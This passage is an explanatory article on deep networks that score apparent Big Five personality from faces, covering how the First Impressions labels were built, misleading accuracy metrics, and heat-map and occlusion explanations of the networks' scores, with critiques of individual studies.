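# Explaining deep networks that predict personality from faces: heat maps, occlusion, face images and facial action units

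## What does a network that scores personality from a face actually predict?

Automatic personality recognition is a branch of computer vision in which researchers train a model to rate people's character from photographs or short videos. The model is usually a deep neural network, a long chain of simple calculations with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights on examples until the outputs come close to the answers that people gave. The trained network takes a picture of a face and returns five numbers between 0 and 1, one per personality trait. Proposed uses include job interviews, tutoring software and recommendation systems. Nobody can tell why the network gave a score by looking at millions of weights, so researchers also try to explain the scores using heat maps drawn over the face, experiments that cover parts of the image, averaged faces, and measurements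 of facial muscle movements.

The five traits come from the Big Five, the standard model of personality in psychology. They are openness (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness (orderliness and reliability), extraversion (sociability and energy), agreeableness (kindness and cooperation) and neuroticism (proneness to worry and low moods). A Big Five profile places a person on a scale for each trait.

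### Apparent and self-reported personality

Self-reported personality comes from a person's own answers to a questionnaire, which is how psychologists normally measure the Big Five traits. Apparent personality is what other people infer about someone, often within seconds and knowing nothing else about them. The two can disagree, but *Background Hardly Matters* (Ras, Dotsch and colleagues, 2019) points out that apparent traits still matter because they largely determine how others behave towards a person.

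Networks predict apparent traits far better than self-reported ones. Liao, Song and Gunes (2022), in *An Open-source Benchmark of Deep Learning Models*, retrained fifteen networks under matched conditions and tested them on both kinds of label. They measured agreement with the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC), which is 1 when predictions and labels match exactly and 0 when they are uncorrelated. The best average CCC was 0.63 on apparent traits and 0.18 on self-reported traits, where only three networks exceeded 0.15.

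The comparison isn't clean, because the two kinds of label came from different datasets. The self-reports came from UDIVA, a set of recordings of 147 volunteers talking, building Lego and playing card games. The apparent labels came with 10,000 clips of people talking to a camera. Whatever the label, 147 people are very few to train a network on. But little has changed since. Wu, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAHBU*, an open-source toolkit for analysing faces, offer a model of "real" personality for research purposes only, because such models do not yet perform well enough for deployment.

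So the networks in this field mostly predict apparent personality, and the details of how somebody collected those appearances matter a good deal.

### How strangers' comparisons became scores

Most of the research uses the First Impressions dataset, which the competition organiser ChaLearn released in 2016. *ChaLearn LAP 2016*, by Ponce-López, Chen and colleagues, summarises the data and the first contest held on it. The dataset holds 10,000 clips of about fifteen seconds, cut from 3,060 YouTube videos in which one person speaks English to the camera, often at home. About three quarters of the videos supplied two to six clips each. The official split assigns 6,000 clips to training, 2,000 to validation (choosing between versions of a model) and 2,000 to the final test, but many test clips come from the same videos as training clips.

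Annotators compared people in pairs instead of scoring them individually. A worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, saw two clips and chose which person was friendlier, which was more organised, and so on through five adjective pairs, or answered "don't know". A sixth question asked which person the worker would rather invite to a job interview. *Explaining First Impressions* (Escalante, Kaya and colleagues, 2018) reports that around 2,500 workers judged 321,684 pairs this way, so the average clip appeared in about 64 comparisons.

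*Overcoming Calibration Problems in Pattern Labeling with Pairwise Ratings* uses comparisons instead of ratings out of ten because one worker may give a seven where another gives a five, and it is hard to estimate who is generous and who is harsh when each worker rates only a few clips. A harsh worker and a generous one can still agree on which of two people looks friendlier.

A statistical model named after Bradley, Terry and Luce then turns the choices into numbers. It gives every clip *i* a hidden strength *s* on each trait, and assumes that the chance of a worker picking clip *i* over clip *j* depends only on the difference between their strengths:

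$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

Two clips of equal strength each have a 50 per cent chance of being chosen, and a lead of one unit raises the stronger clip's chance to about 73 per cent. A fitting program searches for the strengths that make the workers' choices most likely. The published labels are these strengths on a scale from 0 to 1. An extraversion score of 0.7 therefore shows only where a clip stands relative to the others in this pool of YouTubers. The same person might score very differently in a pool of applicants for accounting jobs.

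| Trait name in the dataset | Score near 1 | Score near 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | imaginative | practical |
| Conscientiousness | organised | sloppy |
| Extraversion | friendly | reserved |
| Agreeableness | authentic | self-interested |
| Neuroticism (reversed) | comfortable | uneasy |

Each trait is represented by a single adjective pair, and some pairs match their trait only loosely. Friendliness reflects agreeableness at least as much as extraversion, and many imaginative people are also practical. A psychological questionnaire would include several questions per trait for this reason.

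The labels are also noisy. According to Escalante and colleagues, the fitted scores reconstructed the workers' ratings with a test accuracy above 0.65, where chance would give 0.5. No two workers saw the same pair, so the original data cannot be used to measure how far people agree. The organisers therefore ran a small follow-up in which 12 participants all judged the same 100 pairs. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when everyone makes the same choice and approaches 1 as the choices scatter. Average entropy ranged from 0.72 for organised versus sloppy to 0.85 for imaginative versus practical. Agreement was better than chance on all five traits, so the participants shared some impressions, though not strongly. Any prejudices the workers had about gender or ethnicity also went into the labels.

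Neuroticism scores are reversed in this dataset. Neuroticism is the only one of the five traits with an unflattering high end, so the organisers replaced it with its opposite. ChaLearn's *Data description* equates "comfortable" with emotional stability, the inverse of neuroticism, so a score near 1 marks someone who seemed at ease. Many papers still label the trait "neuroticism" on their charts, while Ras and colleagues write the N with a bar over it to mean 1 − N. If a paper on this dataset reports that smiling raises the neuroticism output, the network is scoring smiling people as calmer. A reader who misses the reversal will get every sign for this trait wrong, in heat maps, averaged faces and correlations with muscle movements.

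### From a video frame to five numbers

A video frame is stored as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A convolutional neural network, the type used in most of the explanation experiments, slides small patches of weights, called filters, over that grid. At every position, the network multiplies the pixel values under the filter by the corresponding weights and adds up the products. The sum is large where the image resembles the filter's pattern, such as a dark edge above a light one. These sums form a new grid, called a feature map, which shows where in the frame the pattern occurs.

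Each later layer runs its own filters over the previous layer's feature maps. Early maps respond to edges and patches of colour, while later ones can respond to larger arrangements, such as an eye or the corner of a mouth. Training sets the filters' weights.

After the last of these layers comes pooling, which condenses each feature map into a single number, for example its average or its maximum. The network now has a list of numbers, *f*₁ to *f*ₙ, that indicate how strongly each pattern occurred but no longer where. Ventura, Masip and Lapedriza, in *Interpreting CNN Models for Apparent Personality Trait Regression*, write the final step as a weighted sum:

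$$\text{score} = F\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i f_i\right)$$

Each trait has its own weights *w*, and the function *F* converts the sum into the score. In the 2016 networks, *F* also keeps the score between 0 and 1. All five traits use the same feature maps and differ only in the weights of this last step, which is one reason why explanations for different traits can look so alike.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues won the 2016 contest with *Deep Bimodal Regression for Apparent Personality Analysis*, which used a design of this sort for the images and a linear model for the sound. They took a network that other researchers had trained to recognise faces and replaced its final layers. They used both average and maximum pooling at two depths, scored 100 frames per clip, and combined the result with the audio model's prediction. Their mean accuracy was 0.913.

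An audiovisual residual network took third place with an accuracy of 0.911. It has 17 layers for images and 17 for sound, and it joins the two streams just before the final weights. In a residual network, shortcuts add a block's input to its output, which makes deep stacks easier to train. Both designs are old by machine-learning standards, but much of the explanation research examines one of them or a similar network.

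Neither image network models movement. Both are trained on individual frames, and each frame, even one of someone mid-blink, is labelled with the five target scores of the whole fifteen-second clip.

### Why an accuracy of 0.913 flatters

The contest's measure, mean accuracy, is one minus the average distance between label and prediction:

$$A = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |y_i - \hat{y}_i|$$

Here *N* is the number of test clips, *y* the label and *ŷ* the network's score. An accuracy of 0.913 means that the network's score differs from the label by 0.087 on average, not that the network is right 91 per cent of the time.

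Ras and colleagues calculated that ignoring the videos and predicting the average training score for everybody gives an error of about 0.12, or an accuracy of about 0.88. The winning network reduced the error to 0.087, a little over a quarter less. A model that Escalante and colleagues gave only word counts from the transcripts had an accuracy of 0.884, about the same as predicting the average.

The benchmark by Liao and colleagues shows the same compression across a range of networks. These are some of its results for apparent traits, averaged over all five:

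| Network (images only) | CCC | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CNN-LSTM | 0.000 | 0.881 |
| Vision Transformer | 0.035 | 0.882 |
| Swin Transformer | 0.207 | 0.891 |
| 3D-ResNet | 0.319 | 0.895 |
| DAN (the 2016 winner's image network) | 0.578 | 0.909 |
| VAT | 0.630 | 0.912 |

The CNN-LSTM had learned nothing usable in this test, and its accuracy was 0.881. VAT was the best network in the comparison, and its accuracy was 0.912. Everything that separates useless from best fits into three hundredths. (The benchmark also lists an accuracy of 0.990 for its copy of the network by Ventura and colleagues. That must be a misprint, since the same network has 0.913 on extraversion and an unremarkable CCC of 0.599.)

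Similar accuracy scores can also hide differences between traits. VAT scored 0.910 on agreeableness and 0.912 on conscientiousness, but the agreeableness labels lie closer together, so a constant guess is already more accurate there. With the CNN-LSTM standing in for a constant guess, VAT removed about 30 per cent of the error on conscientiousness and only about 16 per cent on agreeableness. The CCC reflects this difference, at 0.68 for conscientiousness and 0.52 for agreeableness.

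One version of the measure would avoid the problem. Escalante and colleagues describe their scores as one minus a *relative* error, which is the error divided by the error of a constant guess. On that scale, the constant guess would score 0 and the 2016 winner about 0.27. But their tables list values around 0.91, so they almost certainly used the plain formula.

This is why a paper needs to report a correlation with the labels as well. The Pearson correlation, which Ras and colleagues used for exactly this reason, measures whether the clips with higher labels also get higher predictions. It ignores whether the predictions sit at the right level or spread as widely as the labels. The CCC counts those faults too:

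$$\mathrm{CCC} = \frac{2\rho\,\sigma_y\sigma_{\hat{y}}}{\sigma_y^2 + \sigma_{\hat{y}}^2 + (\mu_y - \mu_{\hat{y}})^2}$$

In this formula *ρ* is the Pearson correlation, *σ* a standard deviation and *μ* a mean. If a network orders all the clips perfectly and has the right average, but squeezes its scores into half the spread of the labels, its Pearson correlation is 1 and its CCC is 0.8. A network that gives everyone the same score has a CCC of 0, however close that score is to the labels' mean.

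Researchers can draw a heat map even for a network with a CCC of zero. If a paper reports only an accuracy of 0.88 or 0.89, readers cannot tell whether there was anything in the network to explain.

### Where scores stand in 2026

Recent papers have largely switched to reporting correlations. The network in *SVFAP* (2024), which first learns from unlabelled videos of faces, improved the CCC by 0.02 to 0.03 over the best earlier supervised method. The paper also notes that accuracy hardly varied between methods. In November 2026, Wu and colleagues reported a mean CCC of 0.728, the highest in their comparison. The published record they aimed to beat was 0.705, from 2025.

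Their results by trait were 0.634 for agreeableness, 0.705 for openness, 0.737 for neuroticism, 0.779 for conscientiousness and 0.782 for extraversion. The smallest network they tested, with 7.55 million weights, did best, while one with 122 million reached only 0.696. Noisy labels may be part of the reason, since a bigger network cannot predict disagreement among annotators, but Wu and colleagues did not test that.

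Their Pearson correlation is likewise 0.728, which squared means that the predictions account for about 53 per cent of the variation in the labels. That is a real improvement on the networks of 2016, though it comes from the official split and its shared videos. *Perception or Prejudice* (2026) also uses 1,104 of the dataset's test videos to examine multimodal language models, chatbot-style systems that accept video as well as text. It sorts the old scores into five levels and asks each model to rate the person, give reasons and identify the behaviour behind the rating. The target is still based on the crowd comparisons from 2016.

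### Three questions for an explanation

Several of the explanations rely on action units, the visible facial movements numbered in the Facial Action Coding System. For example, AU4 is lowering the brows, and AU12 is pulling up the lip corners, as in a smile.

Suppose a network gives a job applicant 0.8 for extraversion, and a heat map of the applicant's face is red over the mouth. If the map is sound, it shows where the network is sensitive, so changing the pixels around the mouth would change the score. But it doesn't show what the network has learned to detect there. The network could be responding to a smile, lipstick, a beard, or the blur of moving lips, and the red patch would look the same in each case.

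A score for apparent personality can be wrong in two ways. It may not match what strangers would think of the applicant, which one can check against the labels. The strangers may also be mistaken or unfair, and the labels can't reveal this because they consist of the strangers' opinions. Detecting it requires evidence about the applicant, which experiments on the network's pixels can't provide.

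## How does a heat map show which parts of the face raised the score?

The last step of the network is a weighted sum with one term for each feature map. A class activation map (CAM) breaks the same sum down by location instead of by feature map. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, devised it for networks that name the object in a picture, and they mention that it also works for regression, where the output is a number on a scale. The method requires the pooled feature maps to feed into the final weights with no layers in between.

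### Splitting a score into places

Write *u*ᵢ(*x*, *y*) for the value of feature map *i* at position (*x*, *y*). Pooling adds these values up to give *f*ᵢ. (Average pooling also divides by the number of positions, which rescales everything equally.) In the weighted sum, the order of addition makes no difference, so the sum over feature maps and the sum over positions can swap places:

$$\sum_i w_i f_i = \sum_i w_i \sum_{x,y} u_i(x,y) = \sum_{x,y} \underbrace{\sum_i w_i\, u_i(x,y)}_{M(x,y)}$$

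*M* is the class activation map. Its value at each position is the amount that position adds to or subtracts from the total passed to the squashing function *F*. The values at all positions add up to that total.

Suppose a tiny network has two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells. One responds to raised lip corners and has a weight of 0.5 for extraversion. The other responds to lowered brows and has a weight of −0.25. (Real feature maps don't come with names like these.)

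| Position | Lip-corner map | Brow map | CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1 | 2 | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 |
| Top right | 0 | 1 | 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 |
| Bottom left | 3 | 0 | 1.5 − 0 = 1.5 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 1 | 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 |
| Sum | 6 | 4 | 2.0 |

The network would calculate 0.5 × 6 − 0.25 × 4, which is also 2.0, and a standard squashing function would turn that into a score of 0.88. On the heat map, the bottom left cell would be red. The top left cell would look empty even though both patterns occurred there, because they cancelled out.

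Most networks also add a bias to the sum, a constant that has no location in the image. Zhou and colleagues set it to zero because it hardly affected how their networks classified objects. The bias matters more for a score. With a bias of −1, the score in the example drops from 0.88 to 0.73, but the map stays the same.

The maps are also coarse. Zhou and colleagues' maps had 13 by 13 or 14 by 14 cells, and a program then enlarged them to the size of the picture. On a picture 224 pixels wide, each cell of a 14 by 14 map is 16 pixels wide, so a smooth red area over someone's mouth may come from only a few values.

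### Gradient maps and Grad-CAM

An older kind of heat map works on any network whose output changes smoothly with its input. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) calculate the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel, or how fast the output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. One backward pass through the network gives all the gradients. Simonyan and colleagues then drop the plus or minus signs and keep the largest of the three colour values at each pixel. A bright spot on the map marks a place where a small change would move the score, but the map doesn't show in which direction.

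Even with the sign, a gradient measures sensitivity, which differs from contribution. Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, explain the difference with a linear model, where each input *x*ᵢ has a fixed weight *w*ᵢ. The gradient is just *w*ᵢ, so every input gets the same explanation. The contribution also depends on how far the input lies from some reference input *x̃*:

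$$R_i = w_i\,(x_i - \tilde{x}_i)$$

In the example above, the sensitivity to raised lip corners is 0.5 for every face. The contribution of raised lip corners, compared with a face without them, is 3.0 for the face in the table and zero for someone whose lip corners don't move. Signed gradients are still useful for deciding what to test next. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) recommends strengthening a highlighted feature in the input, such as a low-pressure system on a weather map, and checking whether the output changes as expected from physics.

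Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, combined gradients with the class activation map. For each feature map *A*ᵏ they calculate the gradient of the output *y* at all *Z* positions of the map and use the average as the map's weight:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{xy}}, \qquad M_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \max\left(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\right)$$

If the network has the structure that plain CAM needs, these weights match the weights in the network's final layer, apart from a constant factor. Unlike plain CAM, Grad-CAM also works when other layers follow the feature maps, so nobody has to rebuild or retrain the network.

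The maximum in the formula sets every negative cell to zero. This makes sense for naming objects, because the negative cells in a map for "cat" probably belong to something else, such as a dog. But a personality score has no competing category, so a negative cell is a part of the face that lowered the score. An applicant who was marked down for seeming unfriendly would want to see those parts. In the 2 by 2 example, setting negative cells to zero removes the −0.25, and the remaining cells add up to 2.25, more than the total they are supposed to explain.

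Averaging the gradients can also make Grad-CAM highlight areas that the later layers ignore, because each feature map gets one weight for the whole image. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, trained a network that could not use the lower part of the image. Most of the CAM-style methods they tried still gave positive values to that part.

### Higher than what?

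The explanation for an applicant's score of 0.8 for extraversion depends on the score one would have expected instead. When a network decides whether a picture contains a cat, the obvious alternative is that it doesn't. A score on a scale has no such natural dividing line, and Letzgus and colleagues argue that whoever asks for the explanation should choose a reference value.

They illustrate this with an auction in which two people bid 1,100 and 900, and the item sells for the higher bid. Compared with a price of zero, both bidders share the credit about equally, since either one alone would have produced a sale. But if the seller wouldn't have sold below 1,000, only the first bidder explains the profit.

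Heat maps of faces also change with the reference value. Letzgus and colleagues trained a network on about 20,000 photographs to estimate people's age, and explained its estimates relative to 10, 40 and 80 years. Their method passes the output backwards through the layers and divides it among the inputs at each step, so the values in the final map add up to roughly the predicted age minus the reference age. For a 96-year-old, the whole face was red when the reference age was 10, but mostly just the area around the eyes was red when it was 80. In a baby's photograph, the hat became more important as the reference age rose. The network seemed to associate the hat with being older, perhaps because it looked like white hair.

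A CAM has a reference value too, though nobody chooses it. If all the feature maps were blank, the total would be zero and the score would be 0.5, or whatever the bias alone produces. The map therefore explains why the score differs from that value. Subtracting a different reference from the total doesn't help, because that only changes the bias, which the map doesn't show. Letzgus and colleagues had to rewrite the last layers of their network to get a different explanation for each reference. On five small datasets, where they could calculate a more rigorous explanation for comparison, their method had over 22 per cent less error than rescaling the old explanation.

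*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that every method that divides an output into additive parts needs a reference point, stated or not. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) classes Grad-CAM as a "pointwise" explanation, which shows support for a single answer without comparing it with an alternative.

The values in a personality CAM are also harder to interpret than those in the age maps, which are in years and so show how many years the eyes added. A personality CAM is in the units of the total before squashing, so the same value can change the score by different amounts. Removing the 1.5 of the bottom left cell lowers the score in the example from 0.88 to 0.62, but for a face whose total is 5, removing 1.5 lowers it only from 0.99 to 0.97.

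### Measuring whether the maps fall on faces

Ventura and colleagues applied class activation maps to the First Impressions dataset in 2017. They had to modify the 2016 winner's image network before mapping it, because it pools at two depths and joins the results before the final weights. They removed the earlier pooling branch and replaced everything after the last convolutional block with one new convolutional layer, global average pooling and new trait weights. They trained and tested the network on ten frames per clip.

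For each trait, they drew maps for the 50 images with the highest predicted scores. The red areas clearly lay on people's faces. To put a number on this, they ran a face detector, which draws a box around the face, and kept only those parts of each map that reached at least 80 per cent of its maximum. The overlap is the share of this hot area that falls inside the box:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|M_{\text{face}} \cap M_{\text{CAM}}|}{|M_{\text{CAM}}|}$$

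A small hot spot on one cheek gets an overlap of 1, the maximum, because the formula doesn't require the map to cover the whole face. Ventura and colleagues intended this, since they only wanted to penalise heat outside the box around the face. The overlap averaged 0.76 and was at least 0.9 for 72.8 per cent of the maps. The researchers concluded that the face provides most of the information.

Fifty images for each of five traits make 250 maps, and 72.8 per cent of 250 is exactly 182. For the overall average to be only 0.76, the other 68 must have averaged between 0.1 and 0.4. So in more than a quarter of the maps, most of the hot area was typically outside the face box. The network may have been responding to hair, clothes or the room, or the face detector may have missed the face, but the paper doesn't discuss these cases.

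The bigger problem is that 0.76 has no baseline. If a face box fills a quarter of the frame, hot spots scattered at random would have an average overlap of 0.25. But people who film themselves usually sit near the middle of the frame, so a network that always responded most strongly there would score far above 0.25 without detecting any faces. A simple check is to lay each map over the face box from a different clip. The overlap would fall sharply if the maps track faces, and stay near 0.76 if they track the middle of the frame.

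The cut-off used here, 80 per cent of the maximum, keeps only the peak. A lower cut-off, such as the 20 per cent Zhou and colleagues used to outline objects, would also have included weaker responses, including any in the background.

Heat maps of the 50 highest-scoring images for a trait can only show what goes along with high scores. They can't show whether low scores come from a missing smile, a visible frown or a messy bedroom. If high scorers also tend to sit closer to the camera, the selection favours large faces, which the highlighted areas are more likely to overlap.

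Finally, the maps describe the rebuilt network, whose accuracy Ventura and colleagues don't report separately. It probably predicts almost as well as the original, since Zhou and colleagues usually lost only one or two percentage points of accuracy when they rebuilt networks this way. But networks with similar accuracy can produce different maps. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) adapted six existing networks to predict how authentic people found 1,367 AI-generated images, and retrained the final layers of each network ten times. Retraining the same network usually gave similar maps, but maps from different networks mostly agreed only weakly, even when the networks predicted the ratings equally well.

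### What cropping the faces adds

Ventura and colleagues then retrained the network on cropped faces alone, an experiment that doesn't depend on the heat maps. They aligned the faces by the eyes and resized them to 224 by 224 pixels.

| Training images | Mean | O | C | E | A | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole frames | 0.909 | 0.909 | 0.911 | 0.909 | 0.910 | 0.905 |
| Cropped faces | 0.912 | 0.910 | 0.914 | 0.915 | 0.912 | 0.907 |

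Accuracy rose on every trait, and most on extraversion. The rise may be due to chance, because the paper reports a single figure per network and no repeated runs. It may also come from the cropping, which gives the network a larger, aligned face. Both explanations are consistent with the main finding that a network can be just as accurate without seeing the room.

This is better evidence than the heat maps, but it supports a slightly different claim, that the face is enough to reach this accuracy. The network trained on whole frames might still use the room. If tidy people tend to have both tidy hair and tidy shelves, the face network can learn from the hair and the whole-frame network from the shelves, and both will be about equally accurate.

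### A study that found mostly background

Ilmini and Fernando (2023), in *Explaining the Outputs of Convolutional Neural Network*, came to the opposite conclusion with the same dataset. Each of their two models combines a network for single frames, VGG19 or ResNet152, with a recurrent layer that processes ten frames in order. The researchers drew class activation maps for all 2,000 test clips and used a background-removal program to find the person, including hair and clothes. They then calculated the share of highlighted pixels that belonged to the person, first counting all highlighted pixels and then only the bright ones.

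| Trait | VGG19, all | VGG19, bright | ResNet152, all | ResNet152, bright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 35.36% | 35.76% | 38.19% | 51.44% |
| Neuroticism | 36.19% | 35.40% | 36.25% | 46.95% |
| Agreeableness | 36.19% | 35.40% | 32.52% | 36.08% |
| Conscientiousness | 36.19% | 35.40% | 35.58% | 44.14% |
| Openness | 36.19% | 54.00% | 37.37% | 47.68% |

Ilmini and Fernando found that less than 40 per cent of the highlighted pixels were on the person, and concluded that the background influences the predictions more than the person does. This doesn't follow, because they don't report how much of the frame people fill. If the person fills 36 per cent of an average frame, a map that highlighted pixels at random would put about 36 per cent of them on the person. Ilmini and Fernando also give no cut-off for "highlighted". If nearly every pixel counts, the figure for all pixels mostly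 measures the person's size. The ResNet152 column for bright pixels would then be evidence against their conclusion, because the brightest parts of the map fall on the person more often than the rest does.

The VGG19 columns look wrong. Three traits have identical figures to two decimal places, which can happen if the program drew the same map for each trait or if someone copied a row. A plain CAM also needs one weight from each feature map to each trait, but here a recurrent layer sits between them, and the paper doesn't explain how Ilmini and Fernando obtained the weights.

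Their summary of earlier work includes a result that is harder to reconcile with Ventura and colleagues' findings. The team behind the 2016 winner, the network that Ventura and colleagues later rebuilt, examined its feature maps for 12 randomly selected images. The network responded more to the background than to the face, unless the background was plain. Twelve images are very few, but Ventura and colleagues chose theirs by score, so the two sets of images may have shown different things.

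### The same map for every trait

Ventura and colleagues also drew maps for the network trained on cropped faces. The maps mainly highlighted the eyes and mouth, and the researchers saw "no significant differences" between the traits. They report no statistical test, so this is only an impression. But if the maps really are alike across traits, they can't explain why the same person scores high on openness and low on conscientiousness.

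The 2 by 2 example shows how this can happen. Suppose agreeableness has the same weight as extraversion for raised lip corners, 0.5, but a weight of +0.1 for lowered brows, where extraversion has −0.25. The four cells of the agreeableness map are then 0.7, 0.1, 1.5 and 1.1. With a cut-off at 80 per cent of the maximum, only the bottom left cell remains for either trait. The two heat maps look identical, even though lowering the brows reduces the extraversion score and raises the agreeableness score.

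Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured the similarity in *Knowing You at First Glance*, using GlanceFace, a system they built to predict Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI) types. The MBTI sorts people into one of two groups on each of four dimensions, such as feeling (F) or thinking (T), so GlanceFace classifies people rather than scoring them. The labels come from votes on the website Personality Database. For 216 people who weren't in the training data, GlanceFace chose the correct group 71 per cent of the time, averaged over the four dimensions.

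Chen and colleagues combined the heat maps within each of the eight groups and correlated the combined maps. Most pairs correlated above 0.90, and the lowest correlation was 0.84, between feeling and thinking. They concluded that the network uses the same regions for all traits, mainly the eyes, nose and mouth, but that the strength of its response within those regions differs between traits.

That fits what Ventura and colleagues saw, but high correlations are easy to get here because any two averaged maps of aligned faces will correlate if both are bright in the middle and dark at the edges. To judge whether 0.84 is low, we would need to know how well two maps for the *same* group correlate when each is averaged over a different half of its members.

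The method also hides differences between opposites. Feeling and thinking are the two possible answers to one question, so evidence for one is evidence against the other. A signed map of why the network chose feeling over thinking would be the exact negative of the map for thinking over feeling, with a correlation of −1. But Chen and colleagues used Grad-CAM++, a variant that focuses on positive gradients, according to *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025). It explains each answer separately and mostly leaves out the evidence against it. Chen and colleagues partly compensate by also comparing the maps of opposing groups directly, which shows where they differ. They describe all these results as evidence about the model only, not about any link between faces and real personality.

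### Separating what raises a score from what lowers it

Before any of these studies, Grant, Sahm and colleagues (2015) had found a way to keep both kinds of evidence in *Predicting and visualizing psychological attributions with a deep neural network*. They used 2,222 face photographs that volunteers had rated on 22 attributes, including friendly, responsible, trustworthy and emotionally stable. For each attribute, they split the photographs into a high and a low half and trained small networks to tell the halves apart. Average accuracy was 72 per cent, with 84 per cent for happy, 80 for friendly and 63 for calm.

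Their pictures come from deconvolution, which runs the network backwards. They pass a photograph through the network and record where each pooling step found its maximum. Then they keep only the output of interest and send it back through the layers to the pixels, returning values to the recorded positions. Simonyan and colleagues showed that this is nearly the same as calculating a gradient, differing only in how it treats layers that replace negative values with zero.

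Grant and colleagues added a small change to the last layer. The numbers entering that layer are never negative, so a positive weight can only raise the output and a negative weight can only lower it. They set all the negative weights to zero and ran the deconvolution, which gave a picture of the features that count in favour of an attribute. Setting the positive weights to zero instead gave the features that count against it. In the 2 by 2 example, the same method splits the top left cell, which looks empty, into +0.5 and −0.5.

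Grant and colleagues could average these pictures over the whole test set because the faces all had roughly the same pose. The features that raised the "happy" score looked very much like a smile, and those that lowered it lay around the eyes and a down-turned mouth. Smiling also raised the scores for friendly, kind, confident and emotional. For "responsible", the features that lowered the score were much more pronounced than those that raised it. These pictures have recognisable shapes, so they partly show what the network has learned, as well as which parts of the face affected the score.

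Still, people judged the shapes by eye, and averaging hides anything that matters for only a few faces. Selvaraju and colleagues also found that deconvolution gives nearly identical pictures for different answers about the same photograph, which suggests that much of the detail comes from the photograph itself. Randomisation tests check for this by scrambling a network's weights and seeing whether the picture changes.

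The pictures also differed in colour, with features for friendly and happy mainly in the green channel and those for age, gender and attractiveness mainly in red and blue. Grant and colleagues advise against drawing strong conclusions from this, because a network that finds a pattern in one colour channel might have found a similar one in another. They suggest training the same network on greyscale photographs to see whether its predictions get worse.

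## What does covering part of the image reveal?

Class activation maps and gradients both rely on the arithmetic inside a network. Occlusion analysis needs only the inputs and outputs. A researcher covers part of the picture, runs the network again and records how much the score changes:

$$\phi_p = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus p})$$

The first term is the score for the original picture, and the second is the score after replacing region *p* with filler, usually plain grey. Suppose covering an applicant's mouth lowers the extraversion score from 0.80 to 0.74. The difference is +0.06, so something in that region was raising the score. If the score rose to 0.83 instead, the difference would be −0.03, meaning the region had been lowering it.

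The method comes from Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, who wanted to know whether a network that names objects finds the object itself or relies on its surroundings. In outline, it works like this:

1. Run the network on the untouched picture and keep the output.
2. Place a grey square in the top left corner.
3. Run the network again and subtract the new output from the old one.
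4. Restore the picture, move the square along and repeat until it has been everywhere.
5. Colour each position by the size of the change.

One of their pictures showed a Pomeranian and a ball. When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply and the network's prediction changed to "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the most active feature map responded to the lettering, but covering the wheel affected the output more. A strong response inside a network may therefore have little influence on its prediction, which is a good reason to test that influence directly.

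### Sliding a small square over the frame

In *Visualizing Apparent Personality Analysis with Deep Residual Networks*, Güçlütürk, Güçlü and colleagues (2017) ran three occlusion experiments on the First Impressions dataset. They used the audiovisual network that four of them had described in *Deep Impression* (2016) and that had come third in the 2016 contest.

In normal use, this network averages its visual features over every frame of a clip, about 375 frames at 25 per second. For the experiments on images, the researchers gave it only the first frame, along with the whole soundtrack. Covering a mouth in one frame out of 375 would hardly have changed the average. The experiments therefore explain predictions made from a single frame, while the network's contest score of 0.911 came from predictions that used every frame. The researchers don't report how accurate the network is with a single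 frame.

The first experiment used grey squares of 10 by 10 pixels, centred on every fourth point in both directions. At the 456 by 256 pixels that the team had used in 2016, this makes about 7,300 positions per frame, and each one requires another run of the network. For each position, the researchers combined the changes in all five traits into a Euclidean distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{5}\left(s_t - s'_t\right)^2}$$

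The *s* and *s′* values are the five trait scores before and after covering. Squaring the differences removes their signs, and adding them up removes the distinction between traits. If covering one square raises extraversion by 0.03 and covering another lowers conscientiousness by 0.03, both squares get the same colour. The map shows where the network is sensitive, but an applicant couldn't tell from it whether the mouth had raised or lowered a score, or which trait it had affected.

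Güçlütürk and colleagues inspected the maps and found that faces influenced the predictions most. The part of the face that mattered varied substantially between frames, and background objects sometimes had a smaller influence. They give no figures, so their findings are hard to compare with the overlap of 0.76 that Ventura and colleagues measured for their heat maps.

Occlusion with small squares also misses large cues. Each square covers less than a thousandth of the frame, and a smile is still recognisable with one corner hidden. If the map is faint around the mouth, the square may have been too small to hide what the network detects there.

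### Covering one part of the face at a time

The second experiment treated each trait separately and used larger, more meaningful masks. A separate network divided the first frame of each video into six regions: background, hair, skin, eyes (including eyebrows), nose and mouth. The background was everything left over, often including the hands and arms, so a result for "background" may reflect a person's shirt as much as the room.

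Güçlütürk and colleagues covered each region in grey, recorded the change in each predicted trait across the test videos, and used a t-test to check whether the average change differed from zero. Six regions and five traits make 30 tests, so one or two would probably come out significant at the 0.05 level by chance. The researchers therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests.

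| Region | Significant results, in the paper's terms |
|---|---|
| Background | Occlusion increased extraversion and decreased conscientiousness |
| Skin | Occlusion decreased agreeableness and conscientiousness |
| Mouth | Occlusion increased neuroticism and openness |
| Hair | Negatively modulated every trait except conscientiousness |
| Nose | Negatively modulated every trait except openness |
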